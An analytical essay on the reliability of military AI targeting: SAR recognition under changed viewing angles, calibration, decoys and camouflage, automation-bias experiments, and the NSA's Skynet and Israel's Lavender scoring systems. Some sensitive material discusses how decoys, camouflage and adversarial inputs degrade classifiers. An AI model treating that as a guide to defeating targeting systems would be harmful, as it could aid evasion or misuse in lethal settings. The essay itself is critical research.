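MSTAR's training pictures were taken with the radar looking down at 17° below the horizontal, and its test pictures at 15°. This is a small change, though *Towards SAR Automatic Target Recognition* treats it as a test of the network's ability to generalise. Shaya tried much larger changes on ATRNet-STAR, giving every network the same number of training pictures. Accuracy was usually above 80% at the angle a network had trained on. It averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% when it was 30° away and 26% when it was 45° away.

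He suspects that radar shadows and similar features are responsible, but he did not test this. A lorry three metres high casts a shadow about 11 metres long when the radar points down at 15°, and less than two metres long at 60°. But shadows change length fastest at shallow angles, and the networks had most trouble at the steepest angle, so something else is probably involved.

In practice, a military usually has pictures of some vehicles from every angle and of others from only a few. To imitate this, Shaya trained a network on pictures of 30 vehicle types from the test angle and of ten other types only from 45° away. The network recognised the ten types 9% of the time, compared with 22.4% when it had no pictures of any type from the test angle. It mislabelled 89.5% of the test pictures of the ten types as one of the other 30. It had apparently learned to associate the angle itself with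 those 30 types.

This matters most for civilian vehicles, because there are far more kinds of them than any library holds. Shaya calls such mistakes confident misidentifications, although he counted labels and not confidence scores. Software usually has the radar's angle, so he proposes that it pass a picture to an analyst whenever the nearest reference picture comes from a very different angle. An autonomous weapon has no analyst, but its designers could make it hold fire in the same cases.

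### Whether 90% means 90%

To check whether a classifier is calibrated, testers sort its answers into groups of similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of correct answers. A common summary, the expected calibration error, averages the gaps between the two:

Expected calibration error = sum over groups of (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. Suppose a classifier gives 100 answers at 60% confidence, of which 55 are right, and 100 at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 5 and 20 percentage points, so the calibration error is 12.5 points. If the threshold for attack is near 90%, the 20-point gap is the one that matters, and the average understates it.

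Good calibration alone does not make a classifier useful. If half of the vehicles in a test are launchers, software that gives every vehicle a score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell launchers from other vehicles.

A US Air Force test shows that a targeting tool can be far more confident than it is accurate. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence officer, described an experimental tool trained on data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle. The testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles. The tool was right perhaps 25% of the time but 90% confident, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data, but he did not think the Air Force should give up on such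 tools.

Simpson gave only round numbers and did not say whether the errors were missed missiles or false alarms. A missed missile would leave a weapon circling, while a false alarm at 90% confidence could start an attack. An analyst using the system for decision support might have caught either error by looking at the picture.

Engineers can often correct overconfidence by rescaling the scores. If answers scored at 0.9 are right 70% of the time on held-out pictures, the software can display 0.7 instead. But the correction may not hold for pictures unlike those. Simpson's tool could have been well calibrated for slanted views and still have failed from above. A change in the base rate can also make the scores wrong. Suppose a score of 0.9 for "military" is calibrated on a test with equal numbers of military and civilian vehicles, so it means odds of 9 to 1. Where only one vehicle in 200 is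 military, the same score means odds of 9 to 199, a probability of about 4%.

Users also need to know what to do with a score. Pierson (2026), who used to direct analysis at the NGA and strongly favours automation, writes in *Sensing the Threat* that there is little doctrine on handling confidence scores and uncertainty in operations. She thinks organisations without such doctrine fall back on checking by hand. This is sensible, because the meaning of a score changes with the sensor and the place.

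### Decoys and camouflage

Enemies use camouflage and decoys to fool recognition software. Camouflage mainly lowers sensitivity, because the software misses real targets, while decoys lower precision, because it flags false ones. Newswav lists decoys, snow and dense foliage among the things known to hinder Maven. One Ukrainian drone developer told Military Times that automatic targeting detects less than half of targets because of camouflage.

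Testers also have to decide what counts as a correct answer. The tank that the software found in the first Scarlet Dragon exercise was inflatable, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. Finding it was a success because it stood in for a real tank, but in a war the same detection could waste a missile. A test that uses inflatable tanks as targets cannot show whether the software can tell them from real ones, and training the software on them as "tanks" would teach it to treat the two as the same.

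A score against decoys also goes out of date, because the enemy can see which decoys attract missiles and build more of them, or change the paint and nets on its real vehicles. Pierson warns that models trained on fixed datasets may quickly become obsolete for this reason, and that engineers need to keep collecting new pictures. People can also manipulate an input so that a classifier picks the category they want, as MIT's researchers did with the turtle. Ordinary tests reveal little about this weakness, because they measure how often mistakes happen by chance, while an attacker looks for an input that causes a mistake every time.

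Camouflage can also endanger civilians. If an army hides its launchers under tarpaulins, its opponent may lower the classifier's threshold or retrain it to find them. Either change raises the classifier's sensitivity but also makes it more likely to mistake a lorry carrying pipes for a launcher. A test set containing only uncovered launchers and empty lorries would not reveal this problem.

### Where machines do better

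The most favourable result for machines comes from a 2021 US Army test in which algorithms searched satellite images and showed analysts where to look. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan of the 18th Airborne Corps said the software alone had a precision of 44%, people alone about 85%, and people with the software's help more than 95%, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. With the software, the work took about an hour instead of more than 5 hours 20 minutes, because the analysts no longer had to search 700 square kilometres themselves.

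So software that is wrong more often than right can still make people faster and more accurate, because an analyst can reject a bad suggestion in seconds but won't discover a target that nobody looks at. Designers may therefore set a low threshold deliberately, and the 44% may partly reflect that choice. But the number of false alarms has to stay manageable. Manson reports a rate of ten incorrect detections per square kilometre for Ukraine. At that rate, 700 square kilometres would produce 7,000 of them, and an analyst who spent five seconds on each would need almost ten hours. The exercise must have had far fewer, perhaps because the algorithm had to detect fewer kinds of object or the threshold was stricter.

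The usual argument for these systems is scale. Algorithms can identify objects at a larger scale than people can, but not necessarily more accurately, according to the Modern War Institute (2026). Pierson wants machines to make the first pass by default, with analysts scanning images by hand only where there is a reason to. Her strongest point is that nobody could look at all of the imagery, so the alternative to an imperfect detector is often no inspection at all. The work is also tedious, and Trajectory Magazine mentions burnout and errors from fatigue among people who label imagery. Software does not tire, although snow may prevent it from recognising objects.

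Machines can also detect people whom an attack would endanger. *Point, click, destroy* reports that an American analyst took 40 seconds to spot a shepherd walking into view just before a drone strike, and that Maven detected him in less than a second when the team later ran it on the same video. This is a single case, selected for testing the software. But false alarms do less harm here than in a search for targets, since mistaking a bush for a shepherd only delays the strike. A system used to detect reasons to hold fire could therefore have a low detection threshold and still be useful.

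Distinctive military equipment is also easier to recognise. Shaya's network scored 98.5% on MSTAR when given only the vehicle and the ground immediately around it, so the vehicles probably carry enough information to tell a tank from a howitzer, even if networks often use other cues. Finer distinctions are harder. An analyst may only need to know that an object is a tank, but Pierson notes that someone planning a strike may need to know whether it is a T-72 or a more modern T-90, and suitable labelled pictures are difficult to get.

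How far a result applies to autonomous weapons depends on whether a person helped produce it. Analysts and software together achieved the Army's 95%. A weapon would have only the software, which achieved 44%. A stricter threshold might raise that figure, but the software would then miss more targets. According to a National Academies report on testing for the US Air Force, users will judge an AI system against what they had before it. In a wide search, that may be an exhausted analyst or nobody, but a weapon that replaces a drone pilot would be compared with someone who could have looked again.

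### When the right answer is a judgement

Engineers can test whether a machine recognises trucks by photographing a truck from the air, because someone can walk over and confirm what it is. There is no comparable way to check the label "hostile". Suppose two panels of experienced officers watch the same 200 videos of men digging beside roads and mark each man as hostile or not. The panels agree on 150. Engineers then train a classifier on the first panel's answers, and it matches that panel on 190 of the videos, or 95%. Its agreement with the second panel must lie between 70% and 80%. These percentages measure agreement with the panels' judgements, not accuracy against a fact that someone can check, as in the truck test. Using more videos would not change that.

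Testers can improve on this by replacing "hostile" with an act that they can check afterwards, such as burying a bomb. If engineers later dig up the road, they can establish whether a man buried a bomb there, which lets testers measure how often a classifier for "buries a bomb" is wrong. But militaries rarely dig where they have no suspicion, so the records would include few men who were doing something harmless, such as clearing a drain. Even a correct label would not show that a man is still hostile, because he may have surrendered since he buried the bomb.

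The organisers of a staged test know who is playing the enemy, so their script supplies the ground truth. But actors told to look hostile may crouch, hurry and glance around, while soldiers playing farmers may stroll about with their hands in view. A classifier could separate the two groups perfectly and still flag a real farmer who is hurrying to finish before dark.

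## Experiments on people who review machine recommendations

A person who uses a decision-support system is supposed to catch its mistakes. If the software labels the pipe lorry "launcher", an analyst can replay the video, notice that the outline under the tarpaulin looks wrong and reject the nomination. Or she might accept the label and approve an attack on a civilian driver.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. It leads to errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine raised no alert. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a review that found people relied on AI too little more often than too much, although this depended heavily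 on context. Following wrong advice is not always a sign of bias, because someone who relies to a sensible degree on software that is right 95% of the time will still sometimes be wrong.

### What a reviewer can add

On the road with 10,000 vehicles, the software flagged 244, of which 45 were military and 199 were not. Suppose four different reviewers check the flags.

| Reviewer | Military vehicles approved (of 45) | Civilian vehicles approved (of 199) | Precision |
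|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 45 | 199 | 18% |
| Swayed by the machine: keeps 95% of real targets, rejects 20% of false ones | about 43 | about 159 | 21% |
| Careful: keeps 90%, rejects 80% | about 41 | about 40 | 50% |
| Distrustful: keeps 40%, rejects 98% | 18 | about 4 | 82% |

The careful reviewer is 4.5 times as likely to approve a military vehicle as a civilian one (90% divided by 20%). For the swayed reviewer the ratio is only about 1.2, so his approval adds little information to the camera's report. The distrustful reviewer protects civilians best but lets 27 of the 45 military vehicles go.

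An autonomous weapon with the same classifier and enough munitions would attack all 244. It would attack about 159 more civilian vehicles than the careful reviewer would approve, but only about 40 more than the swayed reviewer would. The protection lost by removing the reviewer therefore depends on whether real analysts are more like the careful reviewer or the swayed one.

### The robot that guessed

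*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with a simulated drone mission. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian symbol. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol it had carried and how confident they were. A robot gave its opinion, and participants answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile. To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike.

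The robot told participants that it could process such images but might be wrong. It actually processed no images, and it disagreed with the participants in half of the rounds, whatever the right answer was.

In the first experiment, with 135 students, participants changed their identification 58.3% of the time when the robot disagreed, and in 61.9% of these cases their decision about the missile went against their first identification. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% before they heard the robot to 53.8% when it disagreed. In the second experiment, with 423 American adults online, the corresponding reversal rates were 67.3% and 66.7%, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing. When the robot agreed, participants in both experiments almost always kept their answer.

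These drops in accuracy apply only to the rounds with disagreement. If participants were initially just as accurate in the other rounds, their overall accuracy fell to roughly 63% in the first experiment and 53% in the second.

The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-sized robot in the room had no more influence than a projection of it. In the second experiment, people reversed their decisions in 67.9% of disagreements with a talkative humanoid and 65.1% with a plain device that showed its answers in a text box. This is relevant to targeting software, which usually looks more like the text box.

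The participants may have been reasonable to switch. When there are only two possible answers, someone who is right 72% of the time should switch if an independent adviser who is right more often disagrees. In the second experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85, so switching made sense given what they believed. Their mistake was to believe in the robot's ability, which they could not check because nobody told them which answers were right. An analyst may be in the same position if nobody measures how her software performs in the field.

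Participants were selective about when they deferred to the robot. Those who kept their answer after the robot disagreed had been more confident in it (about 66 out of 100) than those who changed it (about 49). Participants were also less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse. But once the symbols had disappeared, they could check the robot's opinion only against their memory, whereas an analyst can often replay the video.

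### Identifying aircraft

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants used features such as the shape of an aircraft's tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In most of these rounds, they then received advice, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether the advice was right.

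Reliance on the AI rose and then fell as people's background in AI increased, measured by an index of their knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25% and dropped to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. People who got every practice round right switched after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

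The curve counts switches to both right and wrong answers, so it does not directly measure automation bias. The differences are also modest, and the upper end of the curve depends on few people, since only 25 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly. The researchers did not assign participants a level of knowledge, so something else about the people who know most about AI may explain their caution.

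In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. These percentages seem to include trials in which the advice was right. The researchers estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians when they counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups.

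Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which they interpret as widespread algorithm aversion. This figure is doubtful because the analysis appears to include trials in which the AI merely confirmed the cadet's answer, and keeping a confirmed answer is not a rejection of the advice. The 236 cadets each played five easy rounds with a four-in-nine chance of AI advice, so one would expect about 524 trials with such advice before any exclusions, close to the 516 in the analysis.

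The lower rate of wrong switches among cadets is more convincing, but its cause is uncertain. The cadets had training in military decisions and in AI, but they were also better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52%, hardly better than guessing. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the difference. The civilians also took the survey three years before the cadets, when fewer people had used AI tools.

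### Soldiers who distrusted the machine

The largest of these experiments on military personnel found the opposite of automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system. Its abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Shereshevsky writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. More detailed information removed the difference.

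This is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically defer to machines. But reviewers who trust software less than they trust officers may still miss most of the software's errors. For example, they might approve 90% of false nominations from officers and 80% of those from software. A test with planted errors would show how many they miss.

Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. Participants may also take more care when they know researchers are watching, which might partly explain the contrast with reports of 20-second reviews in Gaza. People's own accounts of their reliance are even weaker evidence, because they may not notice how far an adviser has influenced them. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military ethical decisions, participants often questioned a robot's moral understanding, and none said they had followed it blindly.

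### Is a person with a machine better than either alone?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, with participants ranging from doctors to online workers. It measured differences in Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). In tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, as in approving or rejecting a target, the second figure was −0.27.

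The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues describe one set of experiments in which AI alone spotted 73% of fake hotel reviews, people alone 55% and the two together 69%. With pictures of birds, AI alone also scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the machine. In the Army's satellite-image test, analysts likewise outperformed the software and did better still with its help.

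A reviewer can make the combined system less accurate than the machine alone and still be worth having, because accuracy gives missed targets and wrongful attacks the same weight. Suppose half of the 10,000 vehicles are military. The software flags 4,500 of them and 100 civilian vehicles, so it classifies 94% of all vehicles correctly. The careful reviewer approves 4,050 of the flagged military vehicles and 20 of the civilian ones, and overall accuracy falls to about 90%. But if a missed target counts as 1 and a wrongful attack as 9, the total loss also falls, from 1,400 to 1,130.

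The pattern has held for newer AI. For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage and acknowledge that their agents may have missed studies or copied numbers wrongly.

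### What has helped

A remedy helps reviewers tell good advice from bad only if it widens the gap between the share of real targets they approve and the share of false targets they approve. A remedy that makes them approve more of everything moves them towards the first row of the table.

The evidence on AI explanations is mixed. The 2024 analysis found that they made no significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, studies with AI explanations showed larger gains over people working alone, but the comparison was exploratory and other features of those studies could be responsible. *From Text to Trust* (2025) tested written analyses by a language model when people predicted incomes and reoffending, and found no significant change in accuracy or reliance. In the Israeli experiments, more information made participants trust the system about as much as they trusted human officers. The abstract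 describes their evaluation as more thoughtful, but greater trust would be harmful if the system was wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

Displaying the machine's confidence made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis either. The West Point cadets did switch more often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5% of cases) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6%), while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. The cadets' response was sensible, but it could not help them here because the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Confidence scores from an overconfident tool, like the one the Air Force tested, would mislead a reviewer who relied on them.

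Another proposal is to have people make their own judgement before they see the machine's. Holbrook's participants did this in every round and still changed their answer most of the time when the robot disagreed, so it isn't enough by itself. It may have reduced their reliance on the robot, but the study couldn't show this because it had no comparison group that heard the robot's answer first. Holbrook and colleagues point to work by Buçinca and colleagues on "cognitive forcing", measures that make people think before they accept advice, such as a pause for deliberation or advice that appears only on request. These measures reduced overtrust, but the task was planning healthy meals. In targeting, even hiding the machine's answer is difficult, because an analyst who sees only flagged vehicles already knows that the software classified them as suspicious. Mixing in unflagged vehicles would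 hide it better, but would give analysts more work.

The best evidence that training helps is the comparison between cadets and civilians, which cannot separate the effect of training from those of selection and skill. If the curve in Horowitz and Kahn's survey reflects cause and effect, a short introduction to AI might even increase overreliance by teaching wary beginners just enough to trust it too much. Dividing the work between people and AI looks more promising. In the 2026 analysis, results were better when each handled different parts of a task. This is also only a correlation, and the 2024 analysis found only three experiments that assigned separate parts in advance.

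### From the laboratory to a targeting cell

Most participants were civilians with no experience of the task, and experts might do better. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of radiologists by Dratsch and colleagues, which suggests that experience helps but does not solve the problem. The researchers showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which established trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These readers had the image in front of them, so being able to look again does not always protect people from wrong suggestions either.

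No lives were at stake in these simulations, and real stakes might make reviewers more cautious, as the Israeli results suggest. But the simulations also left out exhaustion, a long queue of nominations and a commander who wants targets. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* tested fatigue in a simulated search for undersea threats and found that tired participants became more confident in their false alarms. Automatic cues did not improve detection when participants were alert, but detection with the cues did not get worse with fatigue.

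The objection that random advice is worse than any fielded system's is a strong reason not to apply Holbrook's percentages to fielded systems. A typical fielded system would presumably give useful advice in conditions like those of its training data, and reviewers would often be right to accept it. But better advice can make people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. For example, if one system makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 nominations and its reviewers catch 80% of them, while a better system makes 25 and its reviewers catch 20%, then 20 mistakes get through in both cases.

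War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes automation bias, in which a commander sees the alternatives but gives them too little weight, from the narrowing that occurs when a system removes options before anyone sees them. The experiments in this section cannot measure the effect of this narrowing, because participants see every case they are asked to judge.

A person supervising an autonomous weapon has a different task, because the attack goes ahead unless she stops it. If she fails, it will probably be through an error of omission, by not stopping an attack she should have stopped. Kahn and colleagues could not measure such errors because their participants always saw advice before they could change an answer. If the weapon mistakes the pipe lorry for a launcher, its display may show an ordinary target and give her no reason to intervene.

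## Leaked documents and testimony on systems that score people

Software has to flag the driver of the pipe lorry from records, because militants have no common outline that a drone camera could match to a stored picture. The records show which phone masts his handset connects to, whom he calls, where he spends the night and how often he changes his SIM card. The software compares them with the records of people whom an intelligence agency has already labelled as members of an armed group. The more closely his records resemble theirs, the higher he scores.

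Most public knowledge of systems that score people comes from leaked American slides and from Israeli officers who spoke anonymously to a journalist. On the available evidence, these were decision-support systems, and a person was involved, however briefly, between the scoring and any attack.

### Scoring by likeness

Suppose an agency knows of three couriers. They make 12, 14 and 16 trips between towns each month, and 80%, 90% and 70% of their calls are incoming. One of the simplest classifiers averages the known cases, which gives 14 trips and 80%, and scores people by how close they are to that average. The lorry driver makes 15 trips, and 75% of his calls are incoming because customers ring to ask where their pipes are. If two trips or ten percentage points count as one step, he is half a step from the average on each measure, while each courier is a full step away on at least one. The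 classifier therefore scores the driver as a closer match than any of the known couriers.

Real systems use many more measures and better statistics, but they still search for patterns drawn from known cases. If one of the three men was a travelling salesman whom an informant wrongly denounced, a third of the definition is based on a salesman. The agency also has examples only of the couriers it has identified. A careful courier who leaves his phone at home won't be among them, so the classifier isn't trained to detect people like him. Collecting more data on everyone would solve neither problem.

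Forces can also attack people for their behaviour without establishing who they are, which Americans call a signature strike. *Bomb the area, gas the tunnels*, an investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine, gives a crude example from Gaza. Its sources said Israeli forces bombed vehicles fleeing an attack site in case a senior Hamas figure was escaping, without specific intelligence about who was inside. But almost anyone who can drive away from a bombing will, so flight is poor evidence that a commander is in the car.

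### Skynet: seven couriers and 55 million phones

*SKYNET* (2012), a set of twenty top-secret slides from the US National Security Agency (NSA), describes how the agency searched for al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistan. The Intercept made the slides public in *SKYNET* (2015). The search covered about 55 million phone identifiers that had appeared in Pakistan and nowhere else except Afghanistan. The analysts compared 80 measures of how people called and travelled, instead of following chains of calls from known suspects.

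They had the phones of seven known couriers, each identified by a pair of phone and SIM numbers. They held out one phone at a time, trained a classifier on the other six, and compared the seventh's score with those of 100,000 randomly chosen phones, which they assumed did not belong to couriers. That assumption was fairly safe because even if 1,000 of the 55 million phones belonged to couriers, a random 100,000 would include only about two of them.

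Two versions that averaged the known cases wrongly flagged 20% and 43% of the other phones when set to find half of the couriers. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, cut the false-positive rate to 0.18%. The analysts then searched intelligence reports for more examples, using the word "courier" and keeping the mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns. Adding these numbers to the training data reduced the rate to 0.008%.

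The lower figure is less impressive than it looks. A report containing the word "courier" may be about someone a courier merely met. The analysts also chose the extra phones partly for their travel patterns, so the classifier may have learned the analysts' idea of how couriers travel. 0.008% of 100,000 is only eight phones. If the test still used the seven original pairs, the threshold for finding half of them depended on the middle-ranked pair, and a different courier there could have changed the rate considerably.

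Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) calculated that a false positive rate of 0.18% would produce about 99,000 false flags among all 55 million phones. A rate of 0.008% would produce about 4,400. The precision also depends on the number of couriers, for which the slides give no estimate. The table uses three possible numbers, assuming that the classifier finds half of the couriers, as it did in the test.

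| Courier phones among the 55 million | Courier phones flagged | Precision with 99,000 false flags | Precision with 4,400 false flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 4.8% | 53% |

The analysts concentrated on the top of the ranking. Of the 500 highest-scoring phones, 21 were "tasked", which seems to mean already under surveillance, while a random 500 would include fewer than one. The analysts took this as a sign that they were on the right track, and the ranking did agree with earlier suspicions far more often than chance would. But an agency may monitor a phone for many reasons. The count also rose from 5 to 21 only after the analysts added the phones from the reports, and some of those phones may already have been under surveillance.

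The slide about Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, the Al Jazeera bureau chief, lists his phone as the highest-scoring of those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. Some accounts of the slide make a broader claim, but it does not rank his phone highest of all. It also lists him as a member of al-Qaeda and an employee of Al Jazeera. An analyst who looked up the phone would have found an entry that seemed to confirm the score, although the entry could have been based on the same trips and contacts as the score.

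Patrick Ball, a data scientist at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, called the agency's methods "ridiculously optimistic" because of a flaw in how it trained the classifier, according to Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people*. The slides do not make clear whether the analysts tested the classifier on the same random phones they used to train it. If they did, the actual false positive rate would be higher than reported.

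The claim in that headline goes well beyond the slides, whose findings are labelled preliminary. No public evidence shows that a Skynet score alone triggered a strike. The Benton Institute's *The NSA’s SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* quotes a former director of both the NSA and the CIA as saying in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", but the remark does not link Skynet to any particular death. Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* notes that outsiders do not know whether the NSA later refined the method or dropped it.

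### Lavender

*‘Lavender’* (2024), by the journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine, draws on the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war and were directly involved in AI targeting. They said Lavender analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people and rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It had been trained on the records of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Four of the officers said it had marked some 37,000 people as suspected militants, most of them junior.

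The Israeli military (IDF, 2024) describes Lavender as "a general-purpose database" that organises and cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups. It calls the claim that its tools select targets autonomously "completely false", and kept that position when it updated the statement in October 2026. It also told the Guardian that it does not use any AI system that identifies "terrorist operatives" or tries to predict whether someone is one.

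+972 obtained footage of a 2023 lecture that is hard to reconcile with the broader denial. The speaker, "Col. Yoav", headed the data science and AI centre of Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit. He described a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said the military had first used it in May 2021. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people made the final decisions. Perhaps the military had stopped using that system by 2024, or does not consider a ranking to be a prediction.

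Little is publicly known about which data Lavender used. A 2021 book that the commander of Unit 8200 wrote under a pen name suggests features for a similar machine, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. In a war, many people change phones and move often, whether or not they fight.

### What "90% accurate" could mean

Lavender was at first an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, according to +972, intelligence staff checked several hundred of its targets by hand and found that Lavender had correctly identified a link to Hamas in 90% of cases. The army then approved sweeping use of its lists. In its statements, the IDF mentions no such check and gives no error rate.

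If the account is right, the 90% is Lavender's precision, the share of the people it marked who were militants, and doesn't measure how many militants it missed. About 3,700 of the 37,000 people marked would then have been marked wrongly. If the sample contained 300 names, the margin of error from chance alone would be about 3.4 percentage points either way, so the number wrongly marked could be anywhere from about 2,400 to 5,000. Among 2.3 million people, 3,700 mistakes is a false positive rate of 0.16%, close to Skynet's 0.18%. Lavender's precision would be much higher than Skynet's because militants make up a far larger share of the population in Gaza than couriers do in Pakistan.

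But it is unclear what counted as correct. +972 describes the sample as a check of "affiliation with Hamas", and later treats the other 10% as people outside Hamas's military wing. A policeman could fit the first description but not the second. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) reports that prewar American and Israeli estimates put the military wing at about 25,000 to 30,000 people. If 90% of the 37,000 were fighters, Lavender had identified 33,300 of them, more than the highest estimate. Islamic Jihad's members could account for part of the excess, and the estimates may have been too low. Otherwise, the 90% must refer to a broader category than fighters or to an earlier, shorter list.

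The precision measured on one list also can't be assumed to hold for a longer one. Suppose the staff drew their sample when Lavender had marked 20,000 people, of whom 18,000 were fighters. Their figure of 90% would have been correct for that list. If a lower threshold then added 17,000 people, of whom only 60% were fighters, the precision of the longer list would be about 76%.

The officers said the threshold changed. A senior officer whom +972 calls B. recalled that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that commanders shouted for more targets. The IDF denies striking people by category and says its rules require a separate assessment of each strike.

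The label "operative" was loosely defined even before anyone set a threshold. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. Civil defence workers probably phone one another, hospitals and the police at all hours. If the training data label their records as those of militants, the classifier gives higher scores to other people with similar records, such as ambulance drivers. Another source asked whether someone who had left Hamas, or who helped it without pay, should count as an operative.

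Lavender could also link accurate records to the wrong person. The officers mentioned people who shared a name and nickname with a militant, and people who used a phone that had once belonged to one. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or a stranger.

### Twenty seconds

B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, just long enough to check that the voice on the phone was a man's, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. He felt he had "zero added value" apart from being a stamp of approval. At that speed, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days. At an hour per name, a hundred officers would need more than six weeks.

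Reviewers listened only for a male voice, so the check could catch a phone that now belonged to a target's wife, but not one that belonged to his brother. If the people on the list were men, as the Guardian describes them, the check would have removed almost nobody. It gave no protection to a man whom Lavender had marked by mistake.

The IDF says that an analyst must independently examine every proposed target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander then decides whether to strike. It also says that inclusion in Lavender cannot be the only basis for identifying someone as a target. The IDF is describing its rules, while the witnesses describe what they did. Both accounts could be accurate if officers broke the rules, or if their superiors accepted a 20-second check as an examination. But the accounts conflict directly on the army's instructions, since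 the witnesses say the army told them to treat Lavender's output almost as an order.

After the check, other software tracked the marked people. According to +972, a tool called "Where's Daddy?" sent an officer an alert when a target entered his family's house, and the military then bombed the house. One source said that when the number of attacks fell, he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative. The IDF denies having had any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

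### Gospel and buildings

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other structures as targets. +972 Magazine's earlier investigation, *‘A mass assassination factory’*, brought it to wide attention. A passage reprinted in Longreads' *A mass assassination factory* (2023) says Gospel can "generate" targets almost automatically and far faster than earlier methods could. The IDF says Gospel combines separate datasets and suggests objects for an analyst to examine more closely. The analyst must examine each suggestion thoroughly, and an intelligence officer must approve the result.

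The military sounded less cautious in 2023. According to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), it claimed to be using AI to select many targets in real time, and said Gospel identified enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties. The reporter chose the word "select", which may partly explain the difference.

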